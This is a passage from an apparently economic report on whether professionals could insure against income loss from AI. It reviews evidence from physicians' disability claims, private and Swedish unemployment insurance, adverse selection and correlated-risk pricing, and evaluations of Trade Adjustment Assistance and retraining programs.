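Falling interest rates also hurt the insurers badly, because they invest premiums for decades before paying some claims, and Treasury yields fell from 13.9% in 1981 to 5.9% in 1993. Medical Economics' *Why Is it So Hard to Collect on My Disability Insurance Policy?*, an article by a lawyer who represents claimants, gives falling rates about as much weight as managed care. But the eight insurers were profitable again by 2000, when yields were lower than in 1990, so insurers can evidently withstand low rates if their premiums allow for them.

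Generous terms probably mattered too. Among professionals outside medicine, claim rates were at least 20% higher for policies with lifetime benefits than for policies whose benefits ended between ages 65 and 70. Some of that gap may be adverse selection, since people who expect poor health have more reason to buy lifetime cover. The Society of Actuaries could not separate policies with true own-occupation wording from the rest, so the effect of that wording on claims is unknown.

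Insurers also screened applicants carelessly. They often failed to verify incomes, and some sold policies without much medical information. But neither screening nor policy terms can explain why claims later fell on policies that people already owned. Among policies sold before 1990, claims were 16% lower in 2000–06 than in 1990–94, after adjusting for age. Beal suggests that a stronger economy and better claims management were responsible.

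Better claims management sometimes meant refusing valid claims. According to Medical Economics, a claims handler at UnumProvident, the company formed when Provident and UNUM merged, described monthly savings targets that led the company to terminate legitimate claims. The company eventually settled with insurance regulators in all 50 states. Beal's statistics include only paid claims, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect ill people who received no benefits.

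The evidence suggests that low prices and generous terms caused the original losses, and that the fall in doctors' incomes made them considerably worse. The doctors need not have been faking, because a surgeon with a painful back may reasonably keep operating for $240,000 but stop when the work pays $120,000.

### Physicians' claims after 2010

The losses did not put insurers off doctors for long. By 2008, at least half of the insurers selling individual policies would again sell doctors cover of $15,000 a month, according to Health Watch. Doctors accounted for 22% of new premiums between 2002 and 2006. Beal warned that another upheaval in health care could bring another surge in claims.

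*History Repeats Itself in Physician Group Disability* (Haertzen, 2017) describes a significant increase in doctors' claims under employers' group plans, which insurers had again made more generous. RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) where Haertzen was an executive, noticed the increase in 2012, realized by 2015 that it was lasting, and analyzed 500 claims to measure it. Haertzen attributes the claims partly to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, which she says gave doctors more work and more uncertainty.

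Generous terms do seem to have been followed by more claims again. The evidence that the Affordable Care Act caused the increase is weaker. Haertzen relies on surveys in which the share of doctors with negative morale fell from 67% shortly after the law passed to 54% in 2016, while claims stayed high. At the same time, doctors were getting older and hospitals were buying up their practices. RGA also had a commercial interest in persuading insurers to be stricter.

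Claims from workers other than doctors also respond to economic conditions. Haertzen says disability claims exceeded expectations across several industries in the Great Recession, and in oil and gas during that industry's slumps. Beal and Skwire (2020), in *Milliman's COVID-19 IDI Survey*, listed high unemployment as one way the pandemic might affect individual disability claims.

### The same pattern in Social Security

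The US government's disability program, Social Security Disability Insurance, defines disability much more strictly. As Cox explains, applicants must be unable to do any substantial paid work that exists in the national economy, generally because of a condition that will last at least a year or end in death. In 1989 it paid an individual at most $1,090 a month, which would have replaced little of a surgeon's income.

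The program makes some allowance for people with narrow skills. If an applicant can no longer do their old work, officials consider age, education and whether the person's skills would transfer to work they can still do. A 52-year-old machinist who can now do only seated work, and has no skills that transfer to it, will usually qualify, while a 40-year-old with the same limitations usually will not. These rules reflect that losing an occupation does more harm when there is less time to learn another, but they apply only to people with a serious medical condition.

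Applications also depend on the job market. In a 2003 study of the program's growth after 1984, the economists David Autor and Mark Duggan found that more people applied when demand for labor fell, particularly people with little education. The government had made it easier to qualify, and benefits had risen relative to the wages of low-paid workers. These changes, together with weaker demand for their labor, doubled the rate at which high school dropouts left the labor force after losing their jobs. Like the doctors, these workers had a benefit that held its value while the pay for their work fell.

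Earlier research suggests that many such applicants are in poor health and not just looking for an income. In a 1989 study that Cox describes, the economist John Bound found that rejected applicants worked about as rarely as people who received benefits, and that most reported substantial health problems. A British study that Cox also reviews found that age and medical history predicted disability claims better than local economic conditions did. Both sets of findings can be true if many people work despite poor health and a bad job market determines when they stop.

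### When the insured can influence the claim

A policy against skill obsolescence would be easier to misuse than a disability policy. A disability claimant must at least persuade a doctor, but a consultant whose fees have fallen could enlarge the loss by turning down work. The insurer would struggle to tell whether the consultant could not find clients or was not trying. Insurance against job loss not caused by illness has the same problem.

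A simple condition shows when a claim becomes tempting. Someone who can influence whether they qualify gains financially by claiming if:

benefit + other earnings while claiming > earnings from continuing in the occupation

A healthy specialist earning $240,000 would lose income by giving up work for a disability benefit of $144,000. If the specialist's pay fell to $120,000, the benefit would exceed it. If AI halved pay across a whole specialty, everyone in it with a policy like this would gain a financial incentive to claim at about the same time. Many would have no medical condition and could not claim, but insurers learned in the 1990s that many professionals do have one.

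Requiring everyone to join would reduce adverse selection. Beal cites a study of disability policies issued through employers without individual medical screening. The claim rate was 70% higher when employees chose whether to buy than when the employer enrolled everyone. But compulsory membership would not stop members from claiming once their income fell.

Disability insurers can limit that temptation by tying the benefit to the claimant's current income, so that it falls when the market value of the work falls. An insurer of specialized skills could not do this, because that fall in value is the loss the customer wants to insure. It could pay only part of the loss, as wage insurance does, but a policy that paid half would leave the example specialist with about $716,000 of uncovered loss. An index trigger would prevent the customer from influencing the claim, but it would introduce basis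 risk, the risk that the payout does not match the customer's actual loss.

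## Voluntary job-loss insurance and why little is sold

Job-loss insurance pays after a layoff, even if the worker isn't ill. Most workers in rich countries have some through the state, but it replaces little of a high salary. In New York in early 2016, the maximum benefit was about $420 a week, or 9% of the example specialist's weekly pay of $4,615. A few insurers have tried to sell additional cover, but very few people have bought it.

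### Topping up American benefits

PayCheck Guardian began selling job-loss policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Hendren notes that industry consultants suspected that its customers knew their own situations better than the insurer could.

IncomeAssure, which started in 2011, lasted longer. It raised a laid-off worker's total benefit, including the state's share, to half of their former pay, on salaries of up to $250,000. Payments began two weeks after the job loss and continued for up to 24 weeks. Customers who lost their jobs within six months of signing up got their premiums back instead of benefits. *A Private Unemployment Insurance Question of the Day* (The Billfold, 2016) reports, from an attempt to apply, that independent contractors could not buy it.

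Newsday reported on Barry Winter, a managing director at a Manhattan financial firm who had earned more than $250,000 and paid $315 a month for the policy, or $3,780 a year. After losing his job in 2015, he collected $1,999 a week on top of his state benefit, or about $48,000 over 24 weeks. At that price, the insurer would break even if 7.9% of customers like him lost their jobs each year and all of them stayed out of work for the full 24 weeks. In Hendren's survey data, only about 2.5% of better-paid workers lost their jobs in a year, though layoffs in finance can be frequent. By Hendren's rough calculation, IncomeAssure's prices were more than 500% above expected claims.

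In early 2016 the policy had about 1,000 customers, who paid an average of $900 a year. That July, in SterlingRisk's *INCOMEASSURE® Wage Insurance Gains Strength as Job Security Drops* (2016), the administrator announced that a growing number of workers were turning to it. By late 2018 the policy was closed to new applicants, according to The American Genius. The main alternative was SafetyNet, which paid a lump sum of $750 to $9,000 and was available in ten states. Finder, a comparison site, lists both as closed to new customers.

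David Sterling, the administrator's chief executive, blamed low sales on the difficulty of telling people about the product cheaply. This is plausible, since Winter only heard of it on his car radio. But an executive would probably say the same if people had looked at the product and found it too expensive.

### British policies and Swedish funds

British insurers still sell job-loss cover. Best Insurance withdrew its standalone policy during the pandemic and brought it back in February 2025 (Simons, 2025, *Best Insurance revives standalone unemployment insurance*). A 25-year-old could insure £2,000 a month for premiums starting at £40.20 a month, with benefits lasting six or twelve months. A year after that relaunch, Allianz launched a policy covering accidents, sickness and unemployment, according to the trade magazine COVER. British policies typically pay up to 65% of gross salary for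 up to a year, according to Compare the Market's *Unemployment insurance*.

Voluntary cover is far more common in Sweden. Only Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland have largely voluntary unemployment insurance, historically provided through funds linked to trade unions. Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*, studied the Swedish funds between 2002 and 2009. Every eligible worker had basic cover of 320 kronor per working day, about $35, which replaced less than 20% of the median wage. Workers who also paid a premium to a fund received 80% of their former pay, up to a cap. They had to pay in for twelve months first, but for most of the period the benefits then had no time limit. About 86% of workers bought the fuller cover when it cost around 100 kronor a month before a 40% tax credit.

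The Swedish cap made the insurance much less useful to a highly paid specialist. It limited benefits to 680 kronor a day, or about $1,600 a month at the exchange rate of the time. Someone earning $240,000 a year would have received 8% of their pay. The self-employed could join too, but they had to close their business before they could claim, so a consultant whose fees had halved would have got nothing while still working.

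In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes copying the union link in the United States by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining.

### An AI policy with two triggers

In May 2025 a London startup announced what it called the first income cover for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The policy that Singularity (2025) described would pay up to half of take-home pay for three, six or twelve months. It would pay only if the company's own index of AI displacement in the policyholder's occupation crossed an agreed threshold and the policyholder involuntarily lost a job in that occupation. The index would combine more than 250 signals, including company filings, earnings calls, layoff notices and executives' posts on social media.

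The index would avoid disputes over whether AI caused a particular layoff. Employers often have several reasons for cutting a job, and a claimant could rarely prove which one mattered. But the index would create basis risk. A translator whose agency switched to AI a year before the rest of the industry would get nothing if the index had not yet crossed its threshold. And because the company planned to publish regular updates, people could wait to buy until their occupation looked endangered, unless premiums rose as quickly as the risk.

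It is doubtful that anyone ever held this policy. Singularity named no insurer, gave no prices, and promised instant quotes only "soon after policy launch". Its announcement said established insurers were already underwriting the policies, but Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*, an article in the insurance trade press, reported that the company "will partner" with them. Singularity also claimed backing from Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor. Y Combinator's entry *Singularity* describes a defense-hardware firm in Los Angeles, though the insurance company may have used another name there.

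The table shows the most each arrangement could pay the example specialist over a full year without work. The British figure assumes that the insurer sets no cash limit on the monthly benefit, and the IncomeAssure figure is based on New York's state benefit.

| Arrangement | Most it could pay | Share of that year's lost salary | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IncomeAssure (closed) | $45,000 | 19% | 3% |
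| SafetyNet (closed) | $9,000 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Swedish voluntary cover, 2002–06 | $19,500 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Typical British policy | $156,000 | 65% | 11% |
| Singularity, as announced | under $120,000 | under 50% | under 9% |

The last column makes these policies look better than they are. The $1.43 million excludes months without work, the loss these policies mainly cover. A specialist who went straight into the $120,000 job would get nothing from IncomeAssure, a Swedish fund or a typical British policy, because they pay only while someone is out of work.

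### Many would buy, few do

Many people say they want this kind of insurance. In June 2025, a consultancy asked 1,299 British adults whether they would buy cover against losing their job to AI. Briah, in *Young workers desire protection against job loss to AI*, reported that 63% of workers aged 18 to 34 said they would, compared with 47% of those aged 35 to 54 (the example specialist's age group) and 23% of those aged 55 and over.

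Actual purchases are tiny by comparison. IncomeAssure's 1,000 customers were fewer than one in 100,000 American workers. Best Insurance received 2,903 enquiries in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1,413 in the first, according to Insurance Post's *Demand for unemployment cover doubles*. Not all enquiries lead to sales, and even 2,903 sales would be very few in a country with more than 30 million workers.

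Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to buying, so some of this gap probably comes from people who would lose interest once they saw the premium. Poor marketing may explain some of it too. But neither explains why the premiums were so high.

### What workers know about their own jobs

Hendren argues that little job-loss insurance is sold because workers know too much about their own prospects. In a large US survey of people over 50 and their spouses, workers estimated their chance of losing their job within a year. Hendren compared 26,640 of these estimates with what happened next. On average, workers put the chance at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost their jobs. Even so, among workers with similar observable traits, those whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs.

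People also acted on what they knew. Households spent 2.7% less on food in the year or two before a worker became unemployed, even though the worker's income had not yet fallen. Spouses of people who put their chance of job loss above 50% were about 2 percentage points more likely to start working than spouses of people who put it at zero. People who make these changes when they expect to lose a job would presumably buy insurance too.

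To find out whether this is enough to destroy a market, Hendren calculates what a relatively safe worker would have to pay to share a policy with riskier ones. If someone with risk *p* is willing to buy a policy at some price, people with higher risks will want it at that price too. The insurer therefore has to charge for the average risk of everyone at or above *p*, written here as *A*. The ratio of the pooled price to the worker's own fair price is:

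pooled price ratio = [A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Suppose a worker has a 2% risk of losing their job, and the average risk among everyone at or above 2% is 8%. The odds of job loss at that average risk are about 4.3 times the worker's own odds, so this worker would have to pay a markup of roughly 330% over the fair price. A market can exist only if some workers are willing to pay the markup that applies to them.

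Hendren used three methods to estimate what workers would be willing to pay. The drop in food spending when people become unemployed implies a markup of 16% to 26%. The cuts in food spending they make while still employed and the response of their spouses each imply a markup of about 60%. All three estimates depend on assumptions about behavior, such as how much people dislike risk.

The markup workers would have to pay is much larger. Hendren's best estimate is 336%, with 316% for workers with above-median wages and 474% for people who have been in their jobs for at least five years. Fewer than 2% of this last group lose their jobs in a given year, but the few who expect to are so much riskier than the rest that they raise the price for everyone. Insurers therefore can't solve the problem by accepting only people with steady careers.

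The best estimate relies on assumptions about how survey answers relate to what people really believe. A more cautious method gives only a minimum, about 77% for the full sample and 58% for a policy with a six-month waiting period like IncomeAssure's. Those minimums are fairly close to what Hendren thinks workers would pay, and people who particularly dislike risk might pay 90%. The evidence that adverse selection is a serious obstacle is therefore stronger than the evidence that no price could work.

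Hendren's results also help to explain why the example specialist can buy disability insurance but not job-loss insurance. Hendren's earlier research found no significant private knowledge of disability risk among people healthy enough for disability insurers to accept. Among people whom insurers reject because of existing conditions, the required markup was 66%. Job-loss insurance for ordinary employees would require a higher markup than that.

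### Who buys extra cover in Sweden

Landais and colleagues observed what people bought, so they did not need to rely on survey answers. Swedish workers with the fuller cover spent 135% more days unemployed in the following year than workers with only basic cover.

Adverse selection, moral hazard or both could cause this gap. To separate the two, Landais and colleagues predicted each worker's unemployment from facts largely beyond their control, such as their employer's layoffs. They attributed 25% to 30% of the gap to adverse selection and the rest to moral hazard. In the example, about 4 of the 13.5 extra days would come from the kind of people who bought the cover, and about 10 from having it.

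With this method, any risk the predictions miss will look like moral hazard. A price increase in 2007 allowed researchers to check for this. Workers who then dropped the fuller cover were 20% to 40% more likely to be unemployed than those who had never bought it. Both groups now had the same basic benefits, so moral hazard cannot explain the difference, which disappeared once the researchers accounted for predicted risk.

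Workers were also more likely to buy insurance after their employer notified the government of planned layoffs. The effect was strongest among recent hires, who are laid off first under Sweden's last-in, first-out rules.

Adverse selection did not destroy the Swedish system, largely because the government subsidized the cover. Before 2007, premiums covered only 31% of the extra cost of the fuller benefits. High membership probably also helped, because when 86% of workers belong, those worried about losing their jobs are a minority. A new insurer with no customers is likely to attract the worried workers first. Demand fell only modestly when the government removed the subsidy, and Landais and colleagues estimate that about 83% of workers would buy the cover at an efficient price.

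However, they do not think Sweden should make everyone buy it. The people who declined it valued it at less than it would have cost to insure them, mainly because of moral hazard. Insurers designing cover for specialists face the same risk, since a person who has lost a $240,000 job can easily justify a long search for another.

### When everyone claims at once

Shocks that hit many workers at once were not a major obstacle to job-loss insurance in the past. Hendren found that differences between years explained only 0.19% of the variation in who lost a job. On Hendren's figures, the yearly rate of job loss would still typically vary by about 0.75 percentage points around its average of 3.1%. But for a pool of 10,000 people, holding enough money to cover this variation would add only about 5% to the premium.

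AI could make job losses much more correlated. Suppose 10,000 specialists each have a policy that pays $100,000 and a 1% chance of claiming in a given year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the number of claims will average 100 a year with a standard deviation of about 10, and $12.6 million would cover the claims in 99.5% of years.

Now suppose that the claims come all at once. In most years nobody claims, but each year there is a 2% chance that half the members do. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $500 million. It has to have that money ready, and the investors who provide it want a return for putting it at risk. If that return is 8% a year:

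premium = [expected claims + 8% × (claims in a bad year − expected claims)] ÷ number of members

With independent claims, the insurer needs $2.6 million of capital and charges each member about $1,020. With the common shock, it needs $490 million and charges each member about $4,920, even though the typical member is no more likely to claim.

If Hendren is right that workers would pay 16% to 60% more than the fair price, few would pay over $1,600 for this policy. At that price, the insurer could cover about 850 claims in a bad year, or 8.5% of the pool. Specialists with more to lose might pay more than ordinary workers, but probably not five times the fair price.

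An index like Singularity's would make the problem worse. Hendren suggests that an insurer worried about recessions could adjust its benefits to the national unemployment rate, so that it covered only people's individual bad luck. Singularity's proposed policy would instead pay only after an entire occupation was in trouble.

### Who could carry the bad year

A reinsurer could use the same capital to back several unrelated risks. If it covered five pools like this one, each would have an independent 2% chance per year of owing $500 million. One pool might cover AI and the others earthquakes and storms in different parts of the world. The chance of two or more disasters in the same year would be about 0.4%, so enough money to pay for one disaster would be sufficient in at least 99.5% of years. The cost of capital for each pool would fall to $7.2 million, and the premium would fall to about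 $1,720.

The markup is still 72%, and that figure holds only if the other disasters are unrelated. Mass layoffs among well-paid professionals could also cause mortgage defaults and, as insurers found in the 1990s, disability claims. A reinsurer that also covered those risks would need more capital.

Another approach is to fund the payout in advance. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson has proposed dividing an asset, such as a share in a stock fund, into two claims. The holder of the first gets the whole asset if robots take most jobs by a certain date, and the holder of the second gets it if they don't. A worried worker keeps the first claim and sells the second to someone who isn't worried. Nobody can fail to pay, because the asset already exists. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But the worker is paid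 only if robots take most jobs, which is very unlikely. If AI halved the pay of patent attorneys and left most other workers alone, the attorneys would get nothing.

A government can cover a common shock more cheaply than an insurer because it can borrow after the event. Suppose the government agrees to pay everything above the first $30 million in a bad year. A fair fee would be $9.4 million a year, 2% of the remaining $470 million. The insurer then needs only about $29 million of capital, and the premium falls to about $1,240, within the range that Hendren thinks workers would pay. Taxpayers would owe $470 million in the bad year, possibly while income-tax receipts from the same professionals were falling.

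But a backstop would not keep the most worried specialists from buying first. Hendren's markups apply even to an insurer that can raise capital for free, so on the best estimate a safe worker would need to pay over $4,000 for the policy before the insurer set aside any money for a common shock. To bring that price down, a government would have to subsidize premiums, as Sweden did, or require everyone in the profession to join.

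## Trade Adjustment Assistance and the evidence on retraining

Taxpayers funded Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and workers qualified if the US government found that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Because workers were covered without buying a policy, TAA avoided the adverse selection that makes private job-loss insurance expensive. It has accepted no new groups of workers since 2022, but economists have used its detailed records from decades of operation to test whether retraining restores the earnings of people who lose their jobs.

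### How workers qualified

A claim began with a petition about a particular workplace. A group of three or more workers, an employer, a union or a state career center could file one. Groups of workers filed 38% of petitions and employers filed 36% (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). An investigator at the Department of Labor in Washington then decided whether trade had caused the layoffs, usually within about 60 days. The investigator could subpoena the firm's confidential records.

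Under the rules from 2002, workers qualified if imports had reduced their firm's sales or if the firm had moved production abroad. They also qualified if their firm supplied, or bought from, another firm that trade had hurt in one of these ways. A successful petition, whoever had filed it, covered everyone the workplace laid off over about three years.

Tying aid to imports limited moral hazard, because a worker cannot make imports rise. But employers control layoffs, and Hyman notes that some may have laid off more people after certification, knowing that the government would help those workers.

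Approved workers could take up to two years of job training at public expense, plus remedial classes if they needed them. When their regular unemployment benefits ran out, they could keep receiving the same weekly amount, but for most of that time they had to be in training. Income support could last up to 130 weeks, according to the US Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The program also reimbursed most of the cost of searching for a job elsewhere or moving to one, but these payments made up less than 0.1% of spending. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance through a branch of the program, RTAA.

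Most courses were vocational. Workers commonly trained as computer operators, office clerks and medical assistants. Some chose work close to their old jobs. For example, many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing retrained as sewing machine operators.

### From 1962 to the phaseout

President Kennedy proposed the program in 1962 as part of a law that let the government cut tariffs. He argued that lower tariffs would benefit the country as a whole, and that people hurt by imports "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Congress rebuilt the program in 1974. In 2002 it extended help to suppliers and customers of affected firms, and added a health insurance tax credit and a wage supplement for older workers. The 2015 version also covered service workers.

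Between 1974 and 2016, petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, and investigators approved about 63% of the petitions. In fiscal year 2021 the program cost $633.6 million and certified about 107,000 workers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022). Three quarters of those workers came from manufacturing, which accounted for only 7% of American layoffs (Gresser 2022, *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*). In the mid-2000s about half of certified workers used the program, with rates below 30% in some states and above 80% in others.

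The 2015 law expired on June 30, 2021. A narrower version ran for another year, and on July 1, 2022, the program entered what the law calls termination. Congress had usually renewed the program alongside laws that lowered tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, and by 2022 the government was no longer trying to lower them.

In September 2026 the US Department of Labor still could not certify new workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers certified and laid off before the cutoff keep a lifetime right to training, so the program still receives some funding. The appropriation fell from $466 million for 2023 to about $47 million for 2026, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027.

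People have kept filing petitions anyway. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law does not allow, according to the US Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). They included petitions for 1,976 workers at Cisco, 956 at Google and 300 at the payments company Stripe.

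Several bills would change this. A Senate bill from April 2025 would extend the program to the end of 2031, according to LegiPlex's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025). In the House, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would restore the broader rules that applied until June 2021 and let a single worker file a petition. Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, lists no progress on the House bill since its introduction in March. In October 2026 four senators proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would provide "transition wages" for people who retrain.

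### Participants compared with similar workers

The law entitled every certified worker to help, so researchers could not randomly deny it to some of them. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead compared participants with similar workers outside the program, using data from 26 states on people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. It matched each participant with people from manufacturing in the same local area who had claimed unemployment insurance but were not eligible for TAA.

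The researchers matched participants with non-participants by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics would take part. The characteristics included age, sex, earlier earnings and local unemployment, and later also schooling, occupation and years in the lost job. If two people have the same score but only one took part, the other's earnings indicate what the participant might have earned without the program.

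Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, while the comparison group spent 6 weeks, and 51% of participants received a credential, compared with 21% of the other group. But participants earned much less than the comparison group over the next four years.

| Year after claiming unemployment insurance | Participants' earnings | Comparison group's earnings | Gap in earnings | Gap in weeks worked |
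|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 | −19.4 |
| 2 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 | −18.9 |
| 3 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 | −9.0 |
| 4 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 | −2.0 |

Over the whole period, participants earned about $37,000 less than the comparison group. Many were in class during the first two years, which helps explain their low earnings then. The fourth year is more worrying, because participants worked nearly as many weeks as the comparison group but still earned 17% less. Only 37% of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it.

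The gap in earnings was no longer statistically significant from the middle of the third year for participants under 30, but it remained negative and significant throughout for older participants.

In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen noted that three earlier evaluations had also found the program ineffective at improving participants' employment.

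The matching, however, has a serious weakness. About 93% of participants received the extended income support, which starts only after regular unemployment benefits run out, normally after 26 weeks. So most participants had not found a job in the first six months, while the comparison group included people who had found one within weeks. Two machinists may have the same age, schooling and work history, but one who already has a job offer from a former colleague is unlikely to enroll in a two-year course.

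Schochet and colleagues checked this by comparing participants only with people who had also used up their benefits. In this comparison, TAA appeared to raise employment in the final quarter but have no effect on earnings. They regard this as the most favorable estimate, because the promise of further support may have led some participants to stop looking for work and use up their benefits.

Many trainees also went back to the job market at the worst point of the Great Recession, whereas most of the comparison group had gone back earlier.

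### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman compared workers whose approval depended partly on luck. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and the department assigned cases mainly by who had time. Two similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore have different chances of approval because different investigators handled their petitions.

Hyman measured an investigator's leniency as the share of their other petitions that they approved. Leaving out the current petition ensures that its own merits do not affect the measure. The basic calculation is:

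effect of approval = (difference in later earnings between workers with lenient and strict investigators) ÷ (difference in their approval rates)

Workers whose investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient were about 6 points more likely to be approved. If those workers later earned an average of $600 a year more, approval would have raised the annual earnings of workers whose approval depended on the investigator by $600 ÷ 0.06, or $10,000.

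The method fails if lenient investigators received easier cases or more employable workers. Investigators sometimes specialized in an industry, so Hyman compared cases within narrow industries and adjusted for each investigator's experience. Before the layoffs, workers with lenient investigators had earned about the same as workers with strict ones, as we would expect if investigators were assigned by chance.

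Hyman linked petitions from 24 states and Washington, DC, to the earnings records of about 300,000 workers between 1990 and 2011. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About two thirds of the gain came from working more and one third from higher pay.

The annual gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suggests that the courses taught skills that were in demand for only a few years. If so, some of these workers' new skills became obsolete. The gain did not fade in states where participants trained for longer, though those states may differ in other ways.

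### Why the results clash

The choice of method explains much of the disagreement. When Hyman compared approved workers with rejected ones, using standard adjustments for differences between them, approval appeared to reduce earnings by $964 a year. An estimate from the same data based on differences in investigators' leniency showed a gain of $10,256 a year. An ordinary comparison can make a helpful program look harmful because workers whom trade has clearly hurt are more likely to win approval and may also have worse prospects.

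Leung and Pei (2023) point out in *Further Education During Unemployment* that the studies also measured different things. Schochet and colleagues estimated the effect of taking part in the program for people laid off shortly before a deep recession, and followed them for four years. Hyman estimated the effect of being approved, whether or not the worker used the program, over two decades of good and bad job markets. Hyman's result also applies only to borderline petitions, where approval depended on which investigator handled the case. Any investigator would have approved a petition from a textile mill that had plainly lost its customers to imports, so the result doesn't cover such cases.

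The two studies differ even on whether the program led participants to move. Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market. Schochet and colleagues found very little effect on mobility.

Hyman's method accounts better for the differences between people who retrain and people who don't, so his results are stronger evidence that the program helped some workers. But the estimated gain is suspiciously large. If half of approved workers took part and only they benefited, each participant would have gained about $100,000 over ten years. That equals 37% of ten years' pay at the roughly $27,000 a year these workers earned before the layoffs, from courses that typically cost $7,500 a year. The leniency estimates may be too high, or a larger share of borderline workers than usual may have enrolled.

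Even if Hyman's estimates are taken at face value, the program was not clearly a good use of public money. Hyman estimated its return to society at between 0% and 9.1% a year, after allowing for the economic cost of raising taxes.

### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

Trade mostly displaced factory workers. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studies people from occupations whose tasks AI could do. The full sample has more than 1.6 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (the main federal workforce law) and its predecessor. States often failed to record occupations, so the main analysis covers only 108,215 spells. It matches each trainee with a similar person who received job-search help but no training.

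In the three quarters after the program, trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches. This gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees aiming for occupations highly exposed to AI gained only $1,039 a quarter.

In a revised version that adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to people moving into less exposed work.

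These results are encouraging, but they cover a short period and a small subset of trainees. Workers were not randomly assigned to training, and ambitious workers may be more likely to choose it. The main sample includes only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, although relaxing this rule barely changed the results. Leung and Pei review other recent evaluations, which found that training under the earlier law had either no effect or a lasting negative effect on workers who had lost their jobs.

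Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that moving from them to more AI-exposed work raises pay on average. Legal occupations rank highest, but the largest group among them is paralegals, and a typical move was to become an insurance claims clerk, a job AI could presumably do too. The ranking depends more on how far people moved into exposed work than on how much their pay improved, so a high rank does not mean retraining is safe or lucrative.

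### College after a layoff

Most retraining happens outside these programs, at ordinary colleges. Leung and Pei studied people in Ohio who claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011, comparing those who enrolled at a public community college or technical center within two years of the layoff with similar people who did not.

Enrollees earned less for the first two years. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or about 6%. Among the earliest enrollees, whom Leung and Pei could follow for longer, the gain reached 13% after ten years. By contrast, Hyman found that gains faded among TAA workers, though the evidence from states with longer training fits Leung and Pei's result.

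The gains came from people who changed industries, especially those who went into healthcare. This suggests that what people study matters a great deal. A nursing qualification allows people to do jobs that are legally closed to those without one, whereas a short office-skills course may teach little that other applicants don't already know.

Leung and Pei matched people using detailed earnings histories, which helps, but their method cannot account for motivation. They also could not identify people who had enrolled at private colleges. Only 4% of claims led to enrollment, so the people who enrolled were unusual to begin with.

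### How far this applies to professionals

These studies provide little evidence about people like the example specialist. Hyman left out anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in a year before the petition, partly to exclude managers, who were unlikely to retrain. The AI-exposed trainees had earned about $44,000 a year, and many were former cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives. In 2021 only 19% of the workers TAA certified were college graduates. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether workers in more white-collar jobs will be as resilient.

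Retraining could be more or less useful for highly paid workers than for others. They have more schooling, so they may learn faster and get into a good course more easily. But they also give up more pay while they study, and they need a much better job afterward to make up for what they lost. The advice to move away from AI is also harder for them to follow, because better-paid occupations tend to have more tasks that language models can do.

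Professional training also takes longer than TAA allowed for. An American law degree takes three years, and the program's income support would have run out about six months before graduation. A doctor needs four years of medical school and at least three more of supervised practice, so someone who started medical school at 52 would be nearly 60 before practicing independently.

People who finish a retraining course start again as beginners. A newly qualified lawyer of 55 would have no more legal experience than one of 25, and payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI has hurt beginners first.

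### What the program would have paid the example specialist

The specialist would probably not have qualified, even before 2022. Workers who lost their jobs to AI were eligible only if trade was also a cause, for example because the employer had moved the work abroad. A self-employed consultant whose fees had halved would have had no layoff to base a petition on.

If an investigator did approve the claim, two years of income support at New York's 2016 maximum of about $420 a week would come to about $43,700. Training worth $13,000, the program's average, would bring the total to about $57,000, or 4% of the $1.43 million loss.

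To collect this money, however, the specialist would have to study instead of taking the $120,000 job. Two years of lost pay cost far more than the benefits provide, so retraining makes financial sense only if it leads to a better-paid job for the remaining 13 years. At a 3% discount rate, each dollar a year is worth $1.91 over the first two years and $10.02 over the 13 years after that:

raise needed to break even = ($120,000 − $21,840) × 1.91 ÷ 10.02 ≈ $18,700 a year

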